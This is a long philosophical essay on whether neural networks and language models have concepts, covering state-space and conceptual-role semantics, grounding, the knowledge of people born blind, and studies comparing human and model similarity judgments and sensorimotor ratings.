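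Fodor and Lepore imagine someone who places rocks on only three dimensions, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. You agree with this person about all three. But you also have a dimension for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore don't think the two of you have similar concepts of a rock, even though the other person's space of dimensions fits inside yours.

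This example counts against Churchland's suggestion of comparing only the dimensions two people share, but not against comparing whole distances. Suppose rock and brick are 1 apart on the shared dimensions, and you also place them 5 apart in animacy. Your full distance between them is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, while the other person's is still 1. A few differences like that would lower the correlation, as they should.

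Another of Fodor and Lepore's examples is harder to answer. You believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. How many such differences can there be before we have different concepts of Nebraska? We can't answer that from a correlation of 0.93 without a cut-off for counting concepts as the same. Churchland could say that no cut-off is needed, because meanings can only be similar, not the same. Fodor and Lepore reply that similarity doesn't settle what is true. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but a person in the coma isn't dead. Likewise, a classifier might have a state very similar to a doctor's concept of pneumonia that also covered some cases of bronchitis, and the patient would want to know whether the result meant pneumonia or bronchitis.

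They also ask what gives the dimensions their meaning. As they understand him, Churchland answers that the dimensions get it from causal connections with the world. But if a causal connection with red things is enough for a dimension to mean red, then one with dogs should be enough for a state to mean dog, and the state's position in the space isn't needed to explain its meaning. I think this conclusion is a little hasty, because causal connections didn't settle whether the state that foxes set off at dusk meant cat or cat-or-fox-at-dusk. If the network also has a state for foxes, and treats the two as mutually exclusive, that's some reason to choose cat. So relations among states might help settle what a state means, even if they couldn't give it a meaning alone.

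In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors starts from dimensions instead of neurons. He builds concepts out of qualities such as hue, pitch and weight, which psychologists can look for in people's judgments of similarity. A concept is a region of the space, and he suggests that the region for a natural concept includes everything between any two of its points, so any shade between two reds is also red. This fits colours very well. Fodor and Lepore had already commented that restricting the dimensions to sensory qualities would solve the problem of choosing them, but that not all our concepts are plausibly made of sensations. It's hard to see, for example, how creditworthiness could be built from hue and weight. Gärdenfors also allows dimensions that people learn or that science introduces, but then someone has to explain what gives those dimensions their meaning.

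### Meaning without reference

A related theory focuses on inference instead of distance. If you believe that Tom is a cat, you conclude that he is an animal and expect him to have whiskers, and if you hear scratching at the door, you may conclude that Tom wants to come in. The conceptual role of your representation of cats is its place in this network of inferences, and some philosophers think this role gives the representation its meaning. The theory works well for words that are hard to explain with causal theories. "Unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns, and "the morning star" and "the evening star" seem to differ in meaning although both refer to Venus.

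Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the theory to language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). According to Gubelmann's summary in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), they argue that words can have meaning without reference, and that language models perform well enough to suggest that they have learned conceptual roles. If so, the models have probably learned meanings, and the octopus knew something about coconuts, since it could have worked out from the messages that they grow on trees and that people open them to drink the milk.

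Performance is only indirect evidence of a conceptual role, as the table of recorded falls showed. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge database. It makes no inferences, so none of its states has a conceptual role. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply that language models are not literally like this, because they produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Their reply removes one alternative explanation of the models' performance, but a model could still get from "cat" to "whiskers" because the words often occur together. Defenders of the theory would have to say whether that counts as an inference.

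Putnam's Twin Earth example shows that conceptual role doesn't determine reference, because Oscar and his double make the same inferences about "water" but use the word to refer to different substances. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they argue for meaning without reference. But a state that doesn't refer to water can't be mistaken about water. If Lucie's bank used a model that reasoned fluently about credit but whose words referred to nothing, she couldn't complain that it had got her credit wrong.

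The theory also reverses the usual ranking of machines. People who think meaning requires a link to the world tend to find it more plausible that an image classifier has concepts than that a language model does, because photographs at least connect the classifier to real cats. If meaning is conceptual role, the classifier has the weaker claim, because it stops at the label "cat" and can't go on to infer that the animal has whiskers or hunts mice.

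Gubelmann thinks the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. He starts with another episode in Bender and Koller's story, in which a bear attacks an islander who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail. Gubelmann adds two more islanders who are experts at fighting bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If the octopus had listened to them for long enough, it could give excellent advice without ever encountering a stick. Most people who understand the word "stick", on the other hand, would be no help against a bear. So if we still feel that something is missing, it can't be an ability that an engineer could supply.

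Gubelmann blames the feeling on a theory of meaning. On what he calls correspondence theories, a language is a system of symbols whose expressions get their meaning by being mapped onto things in the world, so one can worry that the mapping is missing. On pragmatic theories, a language is a social practice, and the meaning of an expression consists in the norms for using it correctly. The basic unit is usually a whole act, such as making a claim or a request, and no separate mapping has to come first. Gubelmann thinks Harnad's problem made sense for its original target, the theory that people think by manipulating symbols in an inner language they aren't aware of. Nobody follows social norms for using those symbols, so something else must give them meaning. He doesn't think it's reasonable to credit language models with such an inner language.

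One might object that the norms themselves depend on the world, because it's correct to say "that's a cat" only if that is a cat. Gubelmann could accept this and say that the practice explains the link between the word and cats, whereas his opponents' accounts require the link to exist before the practice can start. That seems fair, but we still need to know when a machine's output falls under a norm. If the ordinary norms applied to SkinVision with its perverse interface, its output would count as accusing a mole of murder. That isn't plausible, and the reason has to do with what SkinVision learned to detect, not with what people do with the words.

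The norms also don't apply to much of what happens inside the network. The middle neuron's 13,483 isn't a word in any language, and no community has rules for using it correctly. Gubelmann's argument might account for what a chatbot's sentences mean without settling whether anything inside the chatbot has content.

### Which one is the cat?

Relations alone can be enough to identify some concepts but not others. Suppose that in some system the representations of cat and dog are 1 apart, and each is 2 away from fox. If you know these distances and are given the three points without their names, you can tell which point is fox, because it's the only one that is 2 away from both of the others. But you can't tell cat from dog, because swapping them changes none of the distances.

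A defender of the relational view will say that three animals are too few. Suppose we add a wolf, 1.5 from dog, 1.5 from fox and 2 from cat. There are 24 ways to assign the four names to four points, but only one matches the distances. The two points 1 apart must be cat and dog. Of the other two points, fox is the one equally far from cat and dog, so the other is wolf. Wolf is nearer to dog than to cat, which shows which point is dog. With ten animals there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the names, and if the distances are irregular enough, only one will match. People have thousands of concepts, so perhaps no two could be swapped without a mismatch in the distances.

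In practice the distances have to be quite accurate for this to work. If wolf were 1.9 from dog and 2 from cat, a measurement error of 0.1 could hide the difference, and many real concepts, such as two breeds of terrier, are almost as hard to separate. A more basic difficulty is that the puzzle was to match unnamed points to a list of named distances, and someone who already knew what "cat" and "dog" referred to had written that list. Without it, the distances show only that four things are arranged in a certain way. Four beads hanging in a room could have the same arrangement in metres, but that would be no reason to conclude that the system represents beads.

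Laakso and Cottrell didn't have to work out which points in different networks correspond, because they labelled each point with the colour sample that had produced it. This was reasonable for comparing networks, but it means that their method uses a causal link to the sample before it compares any distances. A high correlation therefore isn't evidence that distances are enough without that link.

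The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has proposed connecting words to what they refer to by matching a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for pictures of objects. In some experiments, the two vector spaces have had shapes similar enough that a linear mapping, which multiplies every word vector by the same table of numbers, puts the word vectors close to the corresponding picture vectors. A system that learned this mapping could go from the word "cat" to a representation of how cats look, and Søgaard thinks this would ground the word.

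Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, calls the proposal a dead end. He argues that the methods for aligning the spaces introduce "semantic contamination", so the system doesn't learn reference for itself. This might happen if people supply some pairs of words and pictures to start the matching, since those people already know what the words refer to. A method that used only the shapes of the two spaces would avoid this problem, if it worked.

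Eichholtz also argues that having the same shape is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The beads illustrate why it isn't sufficient, and the name "Peano" suggests that it isn't necessary, since people can refer to him even if almost everything they believe about him is false. I find this persuasive. If the matched system does refer to cats, that is in large part because the vision model is connected with actual cats, and the matching passes this connection on to the word.

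His remaining objection is that the system's vectors can't refer to anything because they can't have the right history, which includes a standard of correctness. That objection seems too strong. If developers trained the matched system further and kept the mapping because it led to correct descriptions of new photographs, the system's states would have the kind of history that Coelho Mollo and Millière require. The shape of the spaces would then explain why the mapping was easy to learn, and the training would help explain what the vectors refer to.

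### Recombining concepts

A representation with the right reference and the right neighbours may still not be a concept if the system can't use it in new thoughts. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this a requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) and called it the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry must also be able to think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as a hungry number. Representing cat as close to dog isn't enough to meet the constraint, because the same concept must occur in both thoughts about the cat.

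In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned a similar idea into an argument against neural networks as models of the mind. They relied on what they called systematicity, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with the fact that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". This is easy to explain if thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can change places. If a network's representations have no such parts, they argued, it's a mystery why the two abilities always go together. If the representations do have such parts, the network is just one way of building the symbol system that Fodor and Pylyshyn already believed in.

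It's easy to see the difficulty with vectors. Let Jerry be (1, 2) and Paul be (3, 1), and leave out "loves", which is the same in both sentences. The obvious way to combine two vectors is to add them, but addition gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky found a better way, which he published in 1990. He gives each role a vector too, say (1, 1) for the one who loves and (1, −1) for the one who is loved. To put a person in a role, multiply each number in the person's vector by each number in the role's, then add up the results for the whole sentence:

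| Step | Jerry loves Paul | Paul loves Jerry |
|---|---|---|
| Person who loves, times (1, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Person loved, times (1, −1) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Total | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The totals differ, and a network can recover both people from them. To find who does the loving in the first sentence, the network splits the total into pairs, (4, −2) and (3, 1). It multiplies each pair by (1, 1), number by number, and adds the two products, which gives 2 and 4. Halving these gives (1, 2), which is Jerry's vector. The same steps with (1, −1) give (3, 1), which is Paul's. Jerry can be recovered this way even though none of the four numbers in the total stands for him by itself, and the method works for any two people the network has vectors for.

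Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that (4, −2, 3, 1) doesn't contain (1, 2) the way a written sentence about Jerry contains his name, and that a part that isn't really there can't cause anything. I don't think this is right about networks. A later layer with suitable weights can do the multiplication above and respond to the result, so what the network does next can depend on who loves whom.

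They also objected that nothing forces a network to be systematic. Someone could build one that puts Jerry in the role of lover but never Paul, so Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic without explaining why people always are. But a programmer can also write rules for symbols that accept "Jerry loves Paul" and reject "Paul loves Jerry". Both sides still need to explain why minds don't turn out like that, perhaps by looking at how they learn. Smolensky's method also has a practical problem, which is that the lists grow quickly. If each person is represented by 1,000 numbers and each role by 10, a sentence needs 10,000 numbers, and putting one sentence inside another multiplies the length again.

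A language model can print either sentence about Jerry and Paul, but that doesn't show whether its vectors have reusable parts. Researchers have to test that by examining the model's internals. The three-label network from earlier is a simpler case. It can give a high score to cat or to toaster, but it has no output for a cat on a toaster, or for there being no cat, so it doesn't meet Evans's constraint even if its "cat" refers to cats. SmartCredit doesn't meet it either. A human assessor who thinks that Lucie isn't creditworthy can also think that most of her neighbours are, or that nobody should lend to the bank. SmartCredit could score the neighbours' forms one at a time, but it can't combine creditworthiness with "most" or "nobody".

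## What people and machines learn without direct experience

Someone who has never seen a cat can still think that the cat is hungry, or that nobody on their street owns one. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, that person doesn't need eyes or hands to refer to cats either. But they may know less about cats than someone who has watched and stroked them, and it isn't obvious how much of the concept they could be missing. Some of the best evidence comes from people blind from birth, and there is more from language models trained only on text.

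### Mary and the colour red

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined an extreme case in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a brilliant scientist who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and learns about the outside world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour, such as which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects and what happens in people's brains when they look at one. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts aren't physical.

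Jackson later gave up this conclusion, and other philosophers have suggested that Mary gains only an ability, such as imagining red or recognising it on sight. What she could do while still in the room matters more for the question of concepts. She knew that blood is red and that red is more like orange than like green. With an instrument that measures wavelengths, she could sort red things from green ones and notice her mistakes. She could also wonder what red looks like, which requires some concept of red. So Mary seems to have had the concept all along, without knowing what red is like. Some philosophers add that on leaving the room she gains a second concept of the same colour, a phenomenal concept, which people can get only from the experience.

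An image classifier is almost the reverse of Mary. It can separate photographs of red cars from photographs of green ones, but it can't infer that a red car was probably red yesterday.

### What people born blind know about appearances

Mary knows everything about colour, so we can't learn much from her case about what people learn from ordinary conversation. In a National Eye Institute release (2021), the psychologist Marina Bedny describes a common intuition, dating back to John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow as an isolated fact but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

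In 1978, Marmor asked blind people which colours are alike, and their answers were much like those of sighted people. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, and that they know the colours form a circle. According to Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, Bedny and her colleagues found no difference between blind and sighted people's judgments of which verbs, such as "sparkle" and "shine", have similar meanings.

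Perhaps a person could give all these answers from memory, so Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested for something closer to understanding. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons: a banana's colour comes from the kind of fruit it is, a stop sign's colour helps it do its job, and people choose the colour of a car. Both groups extended this reasoning to invented objects. This is nearly the opposite of Locke's intuition, since the blind participants understood how colour works but were less sure of the isolated facts.

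Animals are harder, because their appearance varies in so many ways. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to rank animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour, given only their names. The groups agreed fairly well about everything except colour, though not perfectly even on size. Both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows.

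Kim and colleagues think the blind participants mostly inferred how an animal looks from other things they knew about it, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. A bat is a mammal that flies, for example, so one might reasonably infer that it has the skin of a mouse and the shape of a bird. If blind people had relied on sighted people's descriptions instead, they should have done best on the features that are easiest to describe. In the study, sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, yet blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour.

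This argument has a gap, because people don't always say what is easy to say. Sighted people have little reason to tell one another that elephants are grey. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, used subtitles to argue that ordinary language gives blind people little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If that's right, the poor results for colour don't count against learning from descriptions, since there were few descriptions to learn from. The bats would still be hard to explain without some inference.

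Blind people may also know an object's colour but use it less than sighted people do. Speed and colleagues describe an experiment by Connolly and others in which most blind participants were very accurate about the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Blind people's associations with colour seem to be weaker too. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that people who went blind early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

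### Barsalou's theory and what blindness shows about it

These findings are a problem for embodied theories of concepts, which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou defended in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). On his theory, thinking of a cat partly re-creates the states your brain was in when you saw cats and stroked them, and having the concept is being able to run such simulations. Barsalou opposed the view that concepts are amodal symbols, which don't belong to any of the senses. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* compares these symbols to words in a language of thought. Barsalou's view has some support from neuroscience, since words for actions activate parts of the brain that control movement.

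If a concept of red required simulations of red, nobody who was born blind could have one. A supporter of Barsalou can reply that blind people have other senses and may build their simulations from those. Speed and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate 100 nouns from 0 to 5 for how much people experience the thing through each sense. The blind participants gave touch an average of 3.35, compared with 2.74 from the sighted ones. (Most had been blind from birth or infancy, though one lost her sight at five.)

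This reply works well for the size of a goat but not for its colour, which nobody can feel. So it seems a person can have colour concepts without simulating colours. Sighted people's concepts may still usually include simulations of what they have seen, which would explain why colour matters more to them when they sort vegetables. Speed and colleagues favour a hybrid theory of this kind, in which people draw on both experience and language.

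In the same experiment, blind participants gave vision an average rating of 4.09 and sighted participants gave it 4.36. The difference was not statistically significant, although with 17 people in each group the study could have missed a modest one. The researchers asked what "people" experience because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise rate vision 0 every time. The ratings therefore measure knowledge about seeing, which someone can have without ever having seen anything.

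### Models that have only read about the world

A language model trained only on text has no sensory experience. Early studies looked at a few kinds of words. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found that such models arrange colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive colours. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed models what "left" meant in small worlds drawn as grids of text, then tested them on related words such as "right". The smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could apply some words it hadn't been shown.

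Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider vocabulary of about 4,400 words. They used two existing sets of human ratings. One covers nine general dimensions, and they used seven of these, including how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to imagine. The other covers how much people experience a thing through six senses (the usual five and sensation inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body. They put the same questions to four models from 2023, four times each, and correlated the answers with people's.

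People don't agree perfectly with one another about such ratings, so the fairest standard for a model is how well one person agrees with another. The table counts the dimensions on which a model was not detectably worse than that:

| What the ratings are about | Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General properties | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
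| Actions of the body | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also compared how people and models arrange whole sets of words, correlating distances much as Laakso and Cottrell did. For the Google models, Gemini and PaLM, the correlation with people was more than 0.2 lower on the senses than on the general properties. For the two GPT models, it was only about 0.02 lower on the senses but about 0.21 lower on actions. So the paper's title is fair about actions but a little too strong about the senses.

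Xu and colleagues mention two reasons the models may have done badly on actions. One is that the models have no bodies. The other, which is simpler, is that people seldom write down how they move. This lack of text could make a model do badly even if it didn't need a body to learn about actions, just as blind people may be unsure about the colour of an elephant because nobody mentions it.

### What training on images changes

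GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. If images helped, GPT-4 should have improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions connected with vision. Xu and colleagues measured this connection as the correlation between people's ratings on each dimension and their ratings for vision. It was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. Dimensions with a stronger connection did improve more. The strength of the connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

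GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, though, and its progress on taste can't have come from pictures, since pictures can't be tasted. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement about taste by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by only 0.05.

Newer models give more reason for doubt. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, five of them sensory. Llama 3.1 learned only from text. On the sensory dimensions, its ratings had an average correlation with people's of −0.16 in the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.73 in the version with 70 billion. Qwen 3, another text model, reached 0.81 with 8 billion parameters, while Qwen 3-VL, a related model of the same size that also takes images, reached only 0.30. A model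 can therefore rate sensory words much as people do without taking images, and taking images doesn't guarantee good ratings. The models also differ in ways other than size and images, so these results don't prove that images do harm.

Actions remain harder. On the one dimension about movement, Claude Opus 4.6 had a correlation of 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of 0.12, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

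A cleaner test would take one language model and add only images. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, tried to approximate this by comparing two sizes of Llama 3.1 with the vision models Meta built on top of them. They gave both kinds of model text-only questions from seven standard tests and used human ratings to score how concrete each question's words were. The vision models answered more questions correctly, 77.5% against 68.0% for the smaller pair and 85.5% against 78.8% for the larger. Their advantage was greatest on the most concrete questions, as one would expect if seeing things helped a model answer questions about them. The larger vision model's own ratings of concreteness were also slightly closer to people's.

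However, Meta stated when it released the vision models in 2024 that it had left the language model's weights unchanged while training the added parts. If that's true of the versions Roy and colleagues used, both models should process a question without a picture in much the same way. An improvement of nearly ten points would then need another explanation, such as a difference in the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that concrete words may simply be more frequent in the training text. They studied only this family of models, so their result needs repeating on models whose training is better documented.

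### Justice, art and other things nobody can see

According to embodied theories, people connect even abstract concepts, such as justice or creditworthiness, with experience through the situations and feelings they associate with them. Somebody who thinks about art, for example, may think of a colourful painting or a feeling of awe.

Chlapanis and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people had listed whatever came to mind for 296 abstract nouns, this time with language models. They asked the models for four properties for each of 293 of the nouns, then sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, feelings and other internal states, social properties, and associations with other words. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer feelings. The researchers also correlated each model's pattern of answers with people's to see whether it used the same kinds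 of property for the same words. The best model reached a correlation of about 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better than small ones.

Some of this gap could come from translation, because people responded to German words and the models received English versions. But Chlapanis and colleagues got similar results from a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and human answers in English. Their conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract concepts is harder to accept, because the best model reached only 0.53 on concrete words, compared with over 0.9 for people. Models seem to list different things from people for both kinds of word, with a larger difference for abstract words.

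The models did much better in the rating task, where the question names the dimension. The best one averaged 0.76 across all 14 dimensions, close to human agreement, which the paper estimates at 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another. So the models can report a word's connection with emotion when asked, but seldom mention emotion unprompted. This resembles the blind participants, who knew the colours of vegetables but didn't sort by them. In both cases, a direct question reveals knowledge that has less influence on how the person or model normally uses the concept.

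### What a rating can tell us

The philosophical question is whether having a concept requires experience. A clear success without experience would show that at least some concepts don't. A failure is less informative, because a larger model or one trained on different text might have succeeded. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests that if nobody can measure a difference between the representations of text-only and grounded systems, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question at hand. That's reasonable if the measurement could have revealed a difference, but ratings may not be able to.

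Xu and colleagues first asked the models how much they experience things by sensing or moving, but the models responded that they had no biological body. Xu and colleagues then asked how much "human beings" experience them, much as Speed and colleagues did with their blind participants. A correct answer to this question shows knowledge of human experience that somebody could have written down. People write that roses smell sweet, and researchers have published the ratings the models were asked to reproduce. Xu and colleagues checked their results against other collections of ratings, but those were public too.

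The models probably didn't simply copy the published numbers. The ratings for actions came from the same collection as those for the senses, so copying should have helped with both. More likely, the models learned what people say about sights and smells from ordinary writing. Blind people learn partly this way too, but because a model can learn ratings from text, a high correlation is poor evidence that it represents a smell anything like the way a person does.

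Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, show how easily such a correlation can change. They started with GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings for vision correlated at −0.08 with people's even though the model can take images as input. Further training on human ratings of English words raised the match between its arrangement of words and people's from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone also improved its English ratings, including those for actions, so it had learned more than a list of answers. Wu and colleagues describe the new representations as more embodied and grounded. But the training gave the model only people's reports of the world, not new contact with it, and training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped very little. The model may mainly have learned how people fill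 in this kind of questionnaire.

The blind participants' errors about bats gave Kim and colleagues a clue to how the participants had reached their answers, which a high score alone would not have done. If a language model described bats as having the skin of a mouse and the shape of a bird, that would be some evidence that it had worked out their appearance in a similar way.

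## Comparisons of how people and machines judge similarity

A language model can learn from text how strongly people think roses smell, but it is less likely to learn whether a rose is more like a candle or a hedgehog, because hardly anyone has written about that. Psychologists have used such comparisons for decades to study how people organise their concepts, and researchers now ask machines to make them too.

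### The odd one out

In a common version of the task, people see three things and pick the one that is least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which describes a method for analysing such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. For a collection called THINGS, 12,340 people made 4.7 million of these choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. Those objects can form about a billion different sets of three, so most sets have no published answer that a model could copy.

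A network can take the same test. Researchers show it the three pictures and record the vector it computes for each. They measure the similarity S of two pictures by multiplying their vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. For pictures i, j and k, the probability that the network pairs i with j, and so leaves out k, is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

where exp(x) means e to the power of x. This is the softmax function that turned a classifier's scores into probabilities, applied to three pairs instead of three labels.

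Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for a frog, (1, 0) for a rabbit and (0, 1) for a cucumber. The similarity of frog and rabbit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Frog and cucumber have a similarity of 1, and rabbit and cucumber 0. The exponentials of these similarities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probability that the network picks the item outside that pair as the odd one out, which is 0.67 for the cucumber, 0.24 for the rabbit and 0.09 for the frog.

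A network that guessed would agree with a person on a third of the triplets. No network can reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. If they split over the frog, the rabbit and the cucumber in the proportions above, a network that always picked the cucumber would match a randomly chosen person 67% of the time, and no other strategy would do better. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same figure, 66.67%, as the ceiling for THINGS. A network that scores 50% there is therefore about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

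Representational similarity analysis compares whole patterns of similarities instead of single choices, much as Laakso and Cottrell did when they correlated the distances in two networks. Here, one set of similarities comes from people, who may have rated pairs of objects from 0 to 10 or arranged pictures on a screen. Similarities from people and networks are on different scales, so researchers commonly correlate only their rank order.

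Suppose people rate the similarity of frog and rabbit at 7, frog and cucumber at 3, and rabbit and cucumber at 1. The network's similarities of 2, 1 and 0 put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. In a second network, the frog is (1, 2) and the other vectors are the same, which gives similarities of 1, 2 and 0. The first two pairs have swapped places, so each differs from people's ranking by one rank. The rank correlation is 1 − 6D / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of pairs and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For the second network, it is 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8), or 0.5.

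### Lizards among the plants

Muttenthaler and colleagues thought that vision models tend to capture small distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but miss larger ones. A dog and a fish look very different, but people know that both are animals. To test the models on distinctions of different sizes, the researchers collected choices from 473 people about three kinds of triplet, with five people answering each one. The table shows how often a model's choice matched the most common human choice, before and after extra training that the researchers call alignment:

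| What the three pictures show | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three members of one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two members of one category and an outsider | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Ordinary image classifiers were already near the human level at picking out the picture from a different category, a task close to the one they were trained on. But when the pictures came from three different categories, one classifier scored 36%, barely better than guessing. The models also seem to have done worse than expected when all the pictures came from the same category, with only one coming close to the human level.

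The way classifiers learn helps to explain their trouble with broad distinctions. In the earlier example of a dog labelled as a cat, the network's error score depended only on the probability it gave to "dog". Mistaking the dog for a toaster would have raised the score no more than mistaking it for a cat, so nothing in the score directly rewarded the network for placing dogs nearer to cats than to toasters. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for why people's judgments of which natural scenes are alike fitted networks trained with a language model's vectors better than networks trained on category labels.

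Muttenthaler and colleagues aligned vision models with human judgments in three steps. They first took SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and adjusted its vectors to imitate people's choices in THINGS. The adjustment multiplied every vector by the same table of numbers and added the same constants, which raised SigLIP's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. They then used the adjusted model, called the teacher, to judge ten million new triplets. Finally, they trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for large changes to their original weights. Most of the judgments used in this training therefore came from the teacher rather than from people.

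After alignment, the models matched the most common choice about broad categories more often than people did. This doesn't mean that they understood the categories better, because a model can beat the human figure just by being less idiosyncratic than an individual person. Suppose four people out of five pick the cucumber and one picks the rabbit. The researchers compare each person with the majority of the other four, so four of the five match and human agreement is 80%. A model that picks the cucumber gets 100%.

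The aligned models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On triplets of broad categories, the models tended to spread their probabilities more evenly over the three options when people took longer to answer. The correlation was about 0.5, up from roughly 0 to 0.18 before alignment.

Before alignment, one of the classifiers had vectors for lizards that were close to those for some plants and fruits, whose pictures had a similar texture, colour or background. After alignment, they were close to the vectors for other animals. This made the network better at generalising from a picture of a lizard to a broader category, such as animals.

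Muttenthaler and colleagues found similar benefits on other tasks. They gave several models one labelled picture per category and tested how well they classified new ones, using ten collections that included birds, flowers and landscapes. Alignment helped in 32 of 40 cases, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate at classifying pets. The aligned models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as different breeds of dog. On a collection of ordinary photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

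These results are more impressive than the improvement Wu, Conde and colleagues got by training a language model on human ratings, because a model can classify a new pet without reporting what people find similar. Part of the benefit could have come from the teacher, which had learned from millions of captioned pictures before it was given any human judgments. There is some evidence that the human judgments affected what the models treated as similar. In a further study, when an aligned model disagreed with a comparison model that lacked the human alignment, every participant sided more often with the aligned one. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgments contain mistakes and may vary between cultures, so an engineer may not want a model to match them perfectly.

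A classifier aligned with human similarity judgments may place its vector for lizards near its vectors for other animals, but this isn't a belief that lizards are animals, because the classifier can't infer anything from it.

### The same choice for different reasons

An accuracy score doesn't show what two systems agree about. To find out, researchers look for the smallest set of dimensions that would reproduce a system's choices. They start with random numbers for each object and adjust them until the similarity formula predicts which object the system will leave out. Then they try to name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

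Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, did this with 4.7 million choices made by models. According to a summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which can also take images. For each model, 66 dimensions were enough to represent the 1,854 objects. The researchers could interpret these dimensions; one had to do with animals, for example, and another with fine-grained patterns. The dimensions resembled those behind people's choices and matched activity in parts of the brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with ours, though they aren't identical.

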